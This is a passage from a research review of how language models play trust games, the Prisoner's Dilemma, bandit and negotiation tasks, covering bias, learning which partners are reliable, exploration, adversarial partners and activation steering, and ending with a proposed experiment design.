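Age, gender and religion also affected the models' answers, mainly when money was involved. Most models recommended lending about $5,000 more to a man than to a woman. Jewish applicants got between $2,000 and $14,000 more, depending on the model, and a 60-year-old got up to $1,700 more in donations than a 20-year-old. Lerman and Dover found weaker and less consistent effects in people. Part of that difference may be statistical. Each model answered each scenario 1,728 times, but only 200 people did, so a human bias of the same size would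 be harder to detect.

The bias in loans favors men, whereas GPT-4 offers more to women in the trust game, so a correction that works for one task could worsen the bias in another. Learning from what partners return may not remove a biased first offer either. If partners repay larger amounts more reliably, as they did in the experiment by Alberti and colleagues, a favored stranger will seem to have deserved the larger offer.

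## How language models learn which partners are reliable

A model that expects too much or too little of a stranger can correct this by watching what the stranger returns. The amounts it sends only partly show how well it learns. Suppose a model sends $5 to partner B, who repaid in 2 of the past 10 rounds. The model may have misread the record, say by counting five repayments instead of two. It may have counted correctly but wrongly concluded that B has a 70% chance of repaying next time. Or it may have sensibly estimated that chance at 25% and sent the money anyway.

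A researcher can separate these failures by also asking the model how often B has repaid so far and how likely B is to repay in the next round. If the count is wrong, the model has misread the history. If the count is right but the forecast is poor compared with the one from the counting rule used for A and B, the model is updating wrongly. If the forecast is good but the investment is bad, the model either isn't acting on what it has learned or is pursuing something other than the highest average payoff. For example, some of the models that Kumar and colleagues trained forecast a profit but still sent very little, which could be either a failure to act on the forecast or extreme caution.

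### Opponents with a fixed defection rate

*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) measured how three older models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, respond to opponents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model faced one opponent at a time, which cooperated with a fixed probability in every round, whatever the model did. The models played 100 games of 100 rounds at each probability, with instructions to get as many points as possible in the long run.

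Llama 2 almost never cooperated with opponents who cooperated in 40% of rounds or fewer. Above 40%, its cooperation rose along an S-shaped curve, most steeply when the opponent cooperated in 60% to 70% of rounds. When the opponent cooperated in more than 70% of rounds, Llama 2 played much like someone who always cooperates.

GPT-3.5's cooperation varied less with its opponent's behavior. It cooperated in 20% to 40% of rounds even with opponents who defected more than half the time. Its cooperation rose gradually as opponents defected less, but never reached 100%. Fontana and colleagues describe both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as forgiving when opponents defect less than 30% of the time, but only Llama 2's cooperation changed abruptly near that rate.

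Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds with every opponent who ever defected, and in nearly all rounds with one who never did. A player who permanently stops cooperating after one defection would produce similar results. An opponent who defects 10% of the time first defects in round 10 on average, and such a player would not cooperate in the remaining 90 rounds. Llama 3 therefore seems to have responded to whether the opponent had defected at all, and hardly to how often.

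Following the opponent's reliability more closely didn't earn Llama 2 more points. Because the opponents' moves didn't depend on the model's, defecting earned more points in every round at every defection rate, so Llama 3 was closer to the best response. The models had no way to detect this at the start, and cooperating with a mostly cooperative opponent is reasonable when it might reciprocate. Cooperating more with more reliable partners, as Llama 2 did, would make more sense for an investor in a trust game, where sending money to a reliable partner is profitable, but a model may not play both games the same way.

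Fontana and colleagues also checked whether the models had misread the prompt by asking them about the rules, what happened in particular rounds, and how often each player had cooperated. The models answered most kinds of question with 80% to 100% accuracy. Llama 2 had done much worse at counting with an earlier version of the prompt that left out the running totals, so some of its later accuracy came from reading the totals in the prompt.

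Llama 2 also had trouble with long records. Against an opponent who always defected, it stopped cooperating within about 5 to 10 rounds. But when the prompt contained the full history, it soon began to cooperate again, and after round 50 it always cooperated. The additional rounds contained only defections, so they gave it no reason to resume cooperating. When the prompt listed only the last ten rounds, Llama 2 kept defecting. The length of the record made no difference to the other two models, though GPT-3.5 took much longer than the others to stop cooperating.

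The researchers therefore showed all three models only ten rounds at a time, which limits how precisely a model can learn a defection rate. An opponent who defects 30% of the time will defect at least five times in about 15% of ten-round stretches, and will then look no more reliable than one who defects half the time.

This design can detect misreading, but it can't show whether a model updated its expectations incorrectly or failed to act on correct ones, because the researchers never asked the models what they expected the opponent to do next.

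### Partners trained to exploit the investor

In *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a real ten-round trust game, again with one partner at a time. The investor had 20 units per round and instructions to maximize its earnings. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-V3, also old models, and compared them with people from an earlier experiment.

The first partner returned 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the tripled sum, chosen at random each round. Each unit sent therefore brought back 1.5 units on average. An investor who knew this and cared only about the average would send all 20 units every time. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 rarely sent more than 10, even right after the partner had returned nearly everything. Gemini 1.5 raised its investment the most after a high return. People and GPT-3.5 reacted moderately, and people invested fairly large amounts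 throughout.

An investor can react strongly to the last return without learning well. With this partner, one return helps predict the next only by improving the estimate of the average. An investor who averages over all rounds should react strongly at first and less as the rounds go on, whereas one who chases the latest result reacts just as strongly in round nine as in round two. Plotting investments against the previous return, as Zhang and colleagues do, doesn't distinguish between these two strategies.

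The researchers then built partners designed to influence each model:

1. They recorded how the model invested with the random partner.
2. They trained a small neural network on these records to predict the model's next investment.
3. They trained another program, the adversary, to play the partner's role against this network. One version learned to earn as much as possible over the ten rounds, and another learned to keep the two players' earnings equal.
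4. They had the adversary play the real model, with the network following the game and supplying its predictions.

The money-seeking adversary earned an average of 377 units against GPT-3.5 and 273 against people, both of which kept investing after low returns. It earned only 205 against Gemini 1.5. Gemini earned 224, slightly more than the 200 an investor keeps by never sending anything. These totals imply that Gemini sent about 11 units a round and that the adversary returned about 40% of the tripled sum. Although the adversary was trained only to make money, it had to make investing profitable for Gemini to keep Gemini investing.

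GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 sent so little to the adversary that it earned less than they did, although it tempted them with occasional high returns. They were also cautious with the partner trained to equalize earnings, steadily reducing their investments even when it returned moderate amounts, so both sides earned little. Gemini invested more after this partner's early high returns and then kept its investments steady. GPT-3.5 kept investing through early rounds in which it got back little or nothing.

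These patterns suggest that Gemini adapted most sensibly, but they don't rank the models by learning speed. Zhang and colleagues didn't calculate how fast the models learned, and they trained a separate adversary for each model, so no two models faced the same partner. They also recorded only the investments, so we can't tell whether GPT-4's small offers came from an overly pessimistic forecast, from ignoring a good forecast, or from caution.

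### Good partners that the investor never tries

All three failures concern how a model uses the record it has. A model that avoids all of them can still choose badly if it never gathered evidence about the best partner.

An investor can have the same trouble as the short-sighted gambler in the bandit problem. Suppose D repays 70% of the time and E repays 90%, each returning half of the tripled sum as A and B do. The investor happens to try D first, makes a profit, and stays with D. Sending $10 to D brings back $10.50 on average, while sending it to E would bring back $13.50, so the investor misses out on an average of $3 a round without seeing any sign of a mistake. Further rounds with a partner will correct an overestimate, but an investor who underestimates a partner and stops sending money gets no new evidence to correct the mistake.

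Zhang and colleagues found signs of this in a second task, a bandit problem in which the model chose one of two planets on each of 100 trips. Each planet yielded gold on 25% of visits. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 tried both planets briefly, then settled on one that had produced gold. After finding no gold, people switched planets about 40 percentage points more often than these models did. GPT-3.5's behavior was closer to that of people.

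Staying with one planet did not reduce the models' average reward, because neither planet was better than the other, but it made the models easy to steer. The researchers trained an adversary to decide when each planet would have gold. Each planet had to have gold on exactly 25 of the 100 trips. They rewarded the adversary only when the model went to a target planet.

| Model | Trips to the target planet, random gold | Trips to the target planet, with the adversary |
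|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% |

The adversary put gold on the target planet early, until the model preferred that planet. It then put gold on the other planet when it predicted that the model would go to the target, so the model rarely saw that gold.

A model can fall for this even if it reads the results correctly and updates on them correctly. Suppose it visits the target planet 94 times and finds gold 25 times, and visits the other planet 6 times and finds none. Starting from a uniform prior, it should estimate a 27% chance of gold on the target and 13% on the other. Preferring the target fits this evidence, but the adversary controlled which evidence the model saw. A partner in a trust game could do something similar by repaying reliably until the investor stops checking the alternatives.

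*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one that trained the adversaries) tested whether models explore enough when one option really is better, using two bandit tasks that people had already done. The paper distinguishes random exploration, which means sometimes choosing an option that doesn't look best, regardless of how much is known about it, from directed exploration, which means favoring the options the player knows least about. When a newcomer C joins A and B, a random explorer may waste money rechecking B, while a directed explorer tests C.

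In the easier task, 45 people had played 20 games of ten choices between two options whose average payoffs stayed the same within a game. In the harder one, 31 people had made 300 choices among four options whose average payoffs started at 20, 40, 60 and 80 points, then moved randomly while tending back towards 50. The expected distance from 50 halves about every 42 rounds, so the option that starts at 80 should average about 65 after 42 rounds and under 53 after 150. A player who finds the best option early and stays with it will soon be relying on outdated information.

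The researchers tested three models that reason at length before answering (o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1) and three that don't (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3). In the easier task, the reasoning models did about as much random and directed exploration as people did. Even the models without reasoning lost no more points than people did by sometimes choosing the worse option.

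Drifting payoffs were much harder for the models. Those without reasoning quickly fell behind people. Reasoning closed the gap in some cases, but the models still did too little useful directed exploration. People came closest to the best possible total, ahead of both the models and the standard bandit algorithms. This suggests that in a trust game, a model may find a good partner when partners stay the same, but may fail to notice when another partner becomes better.

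Zhang and colleagues use a statistical model to distinguish the two kinds of exploration. They assume a rule by which each player estimates the value of each option, then fit how the player's choices depend on those estimates and on the remaining uncertainty. A language model that misread its record would make choices that don't match the assumed estimates, and the analysis could count these as random exploration. The design is therefore better at detecting too little exploration than at detecting misreading or wrong updating, which it detects poorly.

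### Right answers and unchanged play

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about whether models act on what they know. It tested five newer models, of the kind companies might use to run many agents, in a group game. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, players keep what they haven't contributed. If it falls short, there is a stated risk that everyone loses all they have left. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

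In each of 1,000 games, one model played with five scripted partners who all followed the same rule. The researchers found the best response by checking every possible sequence of ten moves. The model should contribute nothing if its partners never contribute, because it can't reach the target alone, or if they always contribute 4, because they reach it without help. The design shows whether the model adjusts to what its partners do, but not whether it tells a good partner from a bad one in the same game, since all the partners in a game are alike.

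Across the 1,000 games, every model contributed something in every game it played. In 186 games a model earned the most it could, which in each case was the usual 20 units. A model that doesn't know its partners' rule may reasonably contribute at first to see what they do, so Huynh and colleagues separated what each model contributed while it could still affect the outcome from what it contributed once it no longer could, usually after six rounds.

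| Model | Partners give 4: while it mattered | Once settled | Partners give nothing: while it mattered | Once settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.5 | 0.0 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 10.9 | 0.0 | 13.6 | 0.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.2 | 1.1 | 7.7 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.3 | 8.1 | 17.8 | 12.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 16.7 | 16.2 | 19.6 | 11.1 |

The average number of units each model contributed per game gives a rough idea of how fast it adapted. With generous partners, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed about two rounds' worth of equal shares in total. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite made its usual contribution until the outcome was settled and then stopped, so it responded more to the state of the pool than to its partners' likely next moves. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 kept contributing when the money could no longer help anyone. Qwen3-235B gave more to a group that contributed nothing (29.9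 units) than to one that contributed its equal share (18.1).

The last two models may have misread the record. Every model correctly answered every question about the rules, 3,600 answers in all, but those questions covered only numbers printed in the prompt, and none were about what the partners had contributed. The prompt also left out the pool's running total, so the models had to add up the history. Bad arithmetic could explain some late contributions to a pool that was already full, but it is a weaker explanation when five partners have given nothing for six rounds.

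In a different set of games, where six copies of one model played together, Huynh and colleagues tested whether models' play matches their answers about which strategy earns more. In separate calls, they asked one of the copies whether a player earns more on average by contributing 2 units every round and reaching the target or by contributing nothing and missing it. Contributing nothing earns more when the risk of loss is below 50%. At a 10% risk, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna answered correctly 97% of the time in rounds one and five. Yet the copies that were asked contributed an average of 20.1 units at a 10% risk, almost the same as the 20.3 units they contributed at a 90% risk.

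The models seem to have known the answer without using it, but there are other explanations. A player who strongly dislikes risk could give the same answers and still pay 20 units to be safe. The question also stated both outcomes, whereas in the game a model had to predict what the others would do.

Games with no risk are a cleaner test, because contributing there only costs the player money. Four of the five models still contributed about as much as usual, but the original prompt did not include a goal. When the researchers added that only the player's own final payoff mattered, contributions fell from 20.9 units to 0.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 20.0 to 1.4 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and from 18.0 to 4.8 for Qwen3-235B. Grok 4.20's contributions barely changed. Much of the apparent failure to act was therefore the models' default behavior when they are not given a goal. The games with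 scripted partners used the original prompt, so a stated goal might have improved play there too.

### When the partner changes every round

An investor who keeps meeting new partners has to rely on their records with others. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared this situation with playing the same partner repeatedly. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played each other in four games. Each model had instructions to maximize its own points. After every round there was an 80% chance of another, and the prompt showed what happened in the last three rounds.

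In one of the games, a trust game, the investor and the partner each choose between two options at the same time. If the investor invests and the partner shares, each gets 10 points. If the investor invests and the partner keeps everything, the investor gets 0 and the partner gets 20. If the investor doesn't invest, the two get 8 points between them. The players' average payoff is therefore 10 when the investor invests and 4 otherwise, regardless of what the partner does. The last column gives an estimate, based on this average, of how often investors invested.

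| Format | Cooperation score, all four games | Average payoff, trust game | Implied rate of investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round only | 0.07 | 4.56 | 9% |
| Same partner every round | 0.59 | 9.31 | 89% |
| New partner, with that partner's record | 0.32 | 8.00 | 67% |
| New partner, with the records of past partners too | 0.23 | 6.55 | 43% |

The score is 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates. Cooperation fell sharply when partners changed, though it fell less in the trust game than across the four games combined.

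Part of the fall is probably because investors have less control over partners who keep changing, as in the simulation by Guo and colleagues. But here, future partners can see a defection. Tewolde and colleagues prove that records can sustain full cooperation among selfish players if the game is likely enough to continue, but the models didn't sustain it.

The models did respond to bad records, defecting 80% to 100% of the time when a new partner had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. An investor who updates sensibly should do the opposite. The comparison isn't quite fair, because partners without a record appear only in the first round, before the models have met any defectors. A model that has since met several may have lowered its expectations of everyone.

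The models cooperated least when they had the records of past partners, even though these records can show whether a defection was a punishment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they also cooperated slightly more with strangers when the prompt showed two past rounds than when it showed three or four. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models handle long histories poorly. That would be a form of misreading and would fit what happened to Llama 2, but it remains a guess because they didn't ask the models to recall the records.

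Some other models cooperate with strangers much more often than people do. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) tested open models in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and told them that their opponent would change from round to round. Several cooperated more than 80% of the time, compared with 28.5% for people. The opponents had no memory, so cooperating with one could not earn better treatment later. Changing partners therefore doesn't make every model more cautious. A high rate of cooperation may be a default that has little to do with what the model has learned about its partners, like the equal shares in the group game.

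Tewolde and colleagues also used GPT-5.2 to classify the reasons the models gave for their moves. When partners changed, 58% of the explanations mentioned uncertainty about the other player's intentions or strategy, more than in any other format. Almost none showed confusion about the rules. The explanations seem to reflect doubt about the partner rather than misunderstanding of the game, but the categories don't show whether that doubt matched the partner's record.

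## How language models divide money among partners

Researchers have barely tested how a language model divides money among partners once it has worked out which ones repay. In one study, a small model divided $100 between two partners, but only once, after reading a description of their past behavior. In others, models picked one partner per round, traded goods with two partners, or invested with whichever partner the program assigned. No published experiment seems to have had a language model divide the same endowment each round among partners who differ only in how reliably they repay.

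### A single split of $100

Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, made the one-off division in Sun and Zhang's allocation task. One partner had returned half of the tripled sum in the past, and the other had returned nothing. If both continue that way, sending all $100 to the first partner brings back $150 and splitting it equally brings back $75, so the investor loses $1.50 for each dollar moved to the second partner. The described partners never vary, so the model has nothing to estimate, and any money it gives the second partner must be a gift, a second chance or a mistake.

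In the partner-choice task, one partner had returned a "fair share" in 8 of 10 games with other players and the other in 2 of 10. The model picked one partner and an amount to send. Under the counting rule used earlier for partners A and B, the model should send everything to the 8-in-10 partner if a fair share means half of the tripled sum. If the model interprets it as 40%, a dollar sent to that partner returns only 90 cents on average, so the model should keep its money.

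Both tasks belonged to a test of activation steering, which changes a model's behavior by altering its internal activity instead of its prompt. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers. Sun and Zhang looked for the direction in which those numbers shift when the model gives forgiving answers:

1. They had Qwen answer a set of dilemmas under prompts that encouraged second chances, and again under prompts that encouraged accountability and caution.
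2. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated from 0 to 100 how forgiving each answer was. They kept a pair only if the answer meant to be forgiving scored at least 50 and its counterpart scored less.
3. They recorded the activity in layer 20 of the model's 28 layers, averaged it over each answer, and subtracted the unforgiving average from the forgiving one. The difference is the forgiveness vector.
4. While the model played, they added a multiple of the vector to the activity in the same layer.

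In symbols,

new activity = old activity + β × forgiveness vector

where β sets the strength. At 0 the model plays as usual. They kept β between −3 and 3, because stronger steering made the answers less coherent.

### Forgiving words, cautious offers

Sun and Zhang steered the model in eight scenarios, including the two with a pair of partners, two trust games with a single partner who had returned nothing before, and a game in which the model could pay $5 to make a greedy player lose $15. When β was positive, GPT-4.1-mini rated the model's answers as more forgiving in every game, but the model's choices became less forgiving in both trust games, the punishment game and the partner-choice task.

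In the trust games, the unsteered model's responses tended to express sympathy for the partner's difficulties and focus on the possible gains from investing. Under strong steering, the model wrote about rebuilding confidence gradually and sent smaller amounts, around $30. People who have been let down often hear similar advice, and it would be good advice in a repeated game, where a small test risks little money and its result can guide the next offer. These games had no next offer, so the model could not use the result of a small test.

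The method may have contributed to the gap. Sun and Zhang built the vector from answers that sounded forgiving, without tying it to the amount a forgiving player would send. GPT-4.1-mini both selected those answers and rated the results, so steering may partly have pushed Qwen toward answers that GPT-4.1-mini rates highly. A similar vector for altruism had the same weakness. In a game where the model could compensate another player for an earlier loss, raising β from 0 to 5 tripled the ratings but increased the payment by only 50%. Judging an agent's allocations by its explanations could therefore be badly misleading.

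Sun and Zhang give no dollar figures for the $100 split in their text and don't list it among the tasks where choices became less forgiving. For the partner-choice task, they don't specify in the text whether the steered model picked the 2-in-10 partner less often or sent less to the partner it picked. Picking that partner less often would raise the model's expected earnings, while sending less to the partner it picked would probably lower them.

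A model that sends $20 to the second, unreliable partner may predict that some of it will be returned, or may tend to give money away regardless. Another experiment by the same researchers suggests that one could be changed to some extent without the other. They made separate vectors from answers about how other people would behave, and adding these changed the model's predictions about others more than adding the vectors for its own behavior did.

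### Choosing between two peers for 50 rounds

In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested repeated partner choice with questions instead of money. A model assigned 50 arithmetic questions, one per round, to either of two peers, which answered correctly with fixed probabilities of 60% and 50%. Before each choice, the prompt listed how many questions each peer had received and how many it had answered correctly, with a reminder that a peer with few attempts might deserve more. Qwen 2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each played the game 30 times.

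All three tended to settle on one peer within the first few rounds and give it nearly all the questions, and in many runs they chose the worse peer. With these two peers, that mistake is small, because it loses at most five correct answers on average. It is also understandable, because even after 25 questions each, the worse peer would have at least as many correct answers as the better one more than a quarter of the time.

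Even when the peers' success rates were 10% and 50%, and favoring the worse one could mean up to 20 fewer correct answers, Qwen still frequently gave that peer nearly everything. Choi and colleagues attribute this to overreacting to early luck, but the 10% peer was also first on the list, so a preference for the first name would produce the same result. GPT-5 explored more than the other two models, though it often settled early as well.

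They then tried to help Qwen with a standard bandit formula, which gives each peer the score

success rate so far + √(ln t / n)

where t is the round and n is the number of questions the peer has had. The second term is a bonus for peers with little evidence. In round 20, a peer with 12 correct answers out of 18 scores 1.07, and a peer with none out of 2 scores 1.22, so the formula gives the second peer another try. The table shows how often the worse peer was still getting most of the questions in the last ten rounds, with success rates of 60% and 40%.

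| Who or what chose the peer | Runs that ended on the worse peer |
|---|---|
| Qwen, from the record alone | 50% |
| Qwen, with the formula in the prompt | 23% |
| Qwen, with scores computed by a program | 0% |
| The formula, without Qwen | 0% |

On its own, Qwen did no better than if it had picked a partner at random in the first round and kept that partner. It followed the scores well when a program computed them, so its difficulty was in working out how much more testing was worthwhile. A company that wants an agent to choose among suppliers might get better results by having ordinary software do that calculation.

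Unlike this task, a trust game with a split lets an investor keep testing other partners instead of settling early on one. The investor can send $9 to its favorite and $1 to someone else in the same round, so it learns more about the second partner while risking only $1. We don't know whether models would use a split this way. They might also react differently to a partner who keeps their money than to a peer who gets a sum wrong.

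### Trading with two partners at once

The study closest to a repeated split of money uses goods instead. In *Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory*, Wang, Zhang and Chen (2025) built a small society of three agents based on the ideas of the sociologist George Homans, who described social life as an exchange of rewards and costs. All three agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model. Each received 15 units of its own resource per round for ten rounds. A single unit was worth 1 point, a set of two different resources 4 points, and a set of all three 9 points. In each round, the agents negotiated and then decided how many units to give each of the other two, but they didn't have to keep their promises.

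Agents traded less with partners who broke promises, and the drop grew with the size of the breach. Later exchanges fell by 33% after breaches worth up to 5 points, by 65% after breaches worth 5 to 10, and by 97% after breaches worth 10 to 15.

I give these figures little weight as evidence of what a model does by default, because the prompts included instructions for much of this behavior. They told agents to favor partners who kept their promises, and to test anyone who had broken an agreement with trades of only 1 or 2 units. They also told agents to start with small trades and said that betrayal is more common near the end, and Wang and colleagues report both patterns in their results. The agents' grading of their responses by the size of the breach is more interesting, because the limit of 1 or 2 units was the same for every breach. But the grading may come partly from another prompt,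 which told agents to rate each other from 1 to 5 and distinguished major betrayals from repeated shortfalls.

A fall in trade with one partner also doesn't mean the other got more, because the agent may have kept the units. The scoring discouraged dropping a partner, because each supplied something the other couldn't. Suppose an agent keeps 5 of its 15 units, gives 5 to each partner and gets 5 back from each. It can make five full sets, worth 45 points. If it drops one partner and swaps 7 units with the other, it has seven pairs and one spare unit, worth 29 points. If it keeps both partners but one delivers only 2 of every 5 promised units, it gets 30 points, so even that partner is just worth keeping.

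This probably helps explain why trade continued after partners broke their promises. When Wang and colleagues ran one society for ten more rounds after a wave of broken promises, exchanges dropped and then gradually resumed. They also had three graduate students each trade with two agents programmed to withhold everything they had promised in round 10, and the students kept trading too. In a trust game, a dollar from one partner is worth the same as a dollar from another, so an investor with one reliable partner has no such reason to go back to an unreliable one.

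### Investing in a community that gossips

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) used money and a multiplier of 3, but the program paired agents at random, so the investor could not choose its partner. The investor decided how much of its endowment to send, and the partner decided how much to return. Agents then switched roles and met someone new. In one version, they also posted public messages about each other that later players could read. Each message had one of five tones, ranging from praise to harsh criticism. Every agent had instructions to care only about its own long-run payoff.

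| Model | Share invested, no gossip | With gossip | Share returned, no gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 70% | 0% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, not reasoning | 20% | 42% | 13% | 45% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 32% | 0% | 25% |
| GPT-4o mini | 39% | 47% | 67% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19% | 24% | 27% | 30% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1% | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
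| Kimi K2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure is an average over only five runs. The standard error for the largest increase is 19 percentage points, and several of the smaller changes could be due to chance.

Returns rose where investment rose. Gossip seems to have worked mainly by making partners more reliable, since a partner who kept everything could now expect worse treatment from others. Investors could not move money from bad partners to good ones within a round, because an investor who read something damning about its partner could only keep its money. One of the prompts also asks for gossip about how generous or exploitative the investor was, so some of the public gossip was about what agents had sent, not what they had returned.

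Zhu and colleagues tested a persistently selfish agent in a different game, where a donor can give up 1 point to give a recipient 5. The other agents helped it less and less as its defections and the criticism of it accumulated. In another test, two agents always defected, praised each other and spread false complaints about everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more on average than these two, partly because they checked the messages against their own experience. Models can evidently use what other agents say to withhold resources from a bad partner, at least when they choose only between helping and not helping.

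### Accurate scores and failed deals

One possible remedy for an investor who divides money badly is a score for each partner. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, using negotiations in which agents divide no money but must decide whose offers to accept. The same five agents played 20 games, bargaining over a project with five open issues. A deal needed four votes, and one agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. Each game contained several deals that suited all four honest agents, so they could always have passed one without the saboteur.

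After every game, each agent scored the others in one of three ways. In the first, the agent counted each party's good and bad acts, and a program turned the counts into a score with the formula of Jøsang and Ismail, giving older games less weight. In the second, the agent used a rubric of five measures, such as how often a party had voted against a deal that failed by a single vote. In the third, the agent chose its own criteria. The scores started at 0.5 and were the only thing agents carried from one game to the next.

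Honest agents quickly identified the saboteur through their scores. Sarker and colleagues concentrated on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, and counted a success when an honest agent scored the saboteur lower than everyone else. In the main set of games, honest agents succeeded in at least 82.5% of assessments by the fifth game. Gemini did best with its own criteria and Grok with the rubric. The counting method came second for both models and was the most dependable.

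Yet agents that only saw their scores reached no more agreements, within the margin of error, than agents without scores. Grok improved only when the prompt also explained how to use the scores in proposing and voting. In the results for Grok below, a "hard bargainer" is an honest agent told to hold out for more than its minimum.

| Scoring method | Two hard bargainers: scores only | Scores and guidance | One hard bargainer: scores only | Scores and guidance |
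|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 45.5% | 50.5% | 35.5% | 68.5% |
| Rubric | 41.0% | 52.0% | 37.0% | 58.0% |
| Own criteria | 46.5% | 53.5% | 45.0% | 68.5% |
| No scores | 41.5% | | 45.5% | |

Guidance raised agreement even without better scores. When the researchers gave guided agents the scores that unguided agents had formed, agreement in the games with one hard bargainer still rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points, so the original scores were already good enough. When every score was instead fixed at 0.5 or drawn at random, and so carried no real information, the same instructions brought no detectable improvement over having no scores. Gemini had more accurate scores on average than the other model, but guidance changed its agreement rate by at most 4 points.

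The agents used the scores to reject the saboteur's proposals more often, accepting 15% to 28% of them, compared with 48% to 60% of those from honest parties. But they failed to settle with the parties they trusted. In the games with two hard bargainers, about 90% of Gemini's failures included a proposal from an honest party that was acceptable to every honest agent but failed because one hard bargainer voted no alongside the saboteur. That voter had usually identified the saboteur, but it recognized in only 0.8% of cases that the saboteur's opposition made its own vote decisive. The hard bargainers' instructions to hold out explain part of this, so agents without such instructions might make better use of what they know.

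An investor can make the same mistake by cutting off bad partners to prevent losses but failing to send more to good ones, which is how the investor profits. In the study by Schotz and colleagues, students who played against scripted partners also lost more by underfunding good partners than by funding bad ones.

### The missing experiment

Two other recent papers address related questions. *Coopshift* (2026) includes a trust game with one investor and two partners, but the investor must either keep all 10 points or invest them all, and both partners receive the same amount under the rules. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) presents 324 scenarios to test whether models rely on imperfect partners as much as the evidence warrants. The scenarios involve shared work, where taking over a task leaves no evidence of what the partner could have done, much as keeping the money leaves no evidence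 of whether a partner would have repaid it.

A direct test needs little more than the standard trust game. Each round, the model gets $10, sends any amounts it likes to four scripted partners, and keeps the rest. A partner who repays returns half of the tripled sum. The four repay in 90%, 70%, 50% and 20% of rounds, whatever they receive and independently of each other. The prompt explains the payoffs and reports every partner's return after each round, but it doesn't reveal the four rates. With these partners, the likely habits lead to clearly different earnings:

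| Division of $10 | Average at the end of the round |
|---|---|
| All to the 90% partner | $13.50 |
| $5 each to the 90% and 70% partners | $12.00 |
| Keep everything | $10.00 |
| $2.50 to each partner | $8.63 |

Ten rounds would be too few to distinguish the 70% partner from the 90% partner reliably. Even if the model sent every partner money in every round, the 70% partner would repay at least as often as the 90% partner in about 19% of games. With 30 rounds, that falls to about 3%. The 90% and 20% partners could then swap repayment rates for another 30 rounds to test whether the model shifts its money to the partner that now repays more often.

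To find out why a model divides money badly, the experimenter should ask it at a few points how many times each partner has repaid and what it expects in the next round. These questions should go in separate calls, because asking them during the game might prompt the model to think about reliability when it otherwise wouldn't.

Four variants would help explain the results:

- **A supplied record.** The model sees 30 rounds of someone else's results and makes one division, as in the tasks of Sun and Zhang. If it does well here and badly in the full game, it probably isn't testing partners enough.
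- **One partner per round.** The model meets the same four partners separately, with a fresh $10 each time. A comparison with the split would show whether competition for the same money makes it stricter with bad partners.
- **No keeping.** The model must send the whole $10, which separates how it ranks the partners from how cautious it is.
- **Random devices.** Four machines pay out at the same rates, so any difference in the amounts reflects how the model treats partners as such.

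Some of the models that Huynh and colleagues tested stopped giving money away once the prompt stated a goal, so the experiment should be run both with and without an instruction to maximize earnings. The order of the partners should change from game to game, in case the model gives more to whoever is listed first. People should also play the same version, because the investors who split their money equally in Alberti and colleagues' study had almost no evidence about who would repay.

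Cost is not much of an obstacle. Wang and colleagues paid about $35 for each ten-round run, but their agents negotiated at length, whereas a split needs only one short answer per round. A hundred games would take 6,000 answers per model. After testing partners who cooperate at fixed rates, experimenters could substitute the partner types of Shah and Pashea, whose chance of cooperating depends on how the investor has treated them. A small offer would still test a partner at little expense, but it could also turn a good partner hostile.

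## How language models respond to betrayal and repair

An investor who keeps sending money to a partner who repays 90% of the time will probably see a default within ten rounds, and then has to decide whether it was a one-off. Most experiments on how language models respond to such lapses use the Prisoner's Dilemma with a single partner, so they can show whether a model cooperates again after a defection but not whether it would move its money to someone else.

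### Never cooperating again

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had models play ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas and told them the number of rounds in advance. Each player earned 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 and the other player earned nothing. One scripted partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4, now an old model, cooperated in the first round and then defected in every later round.

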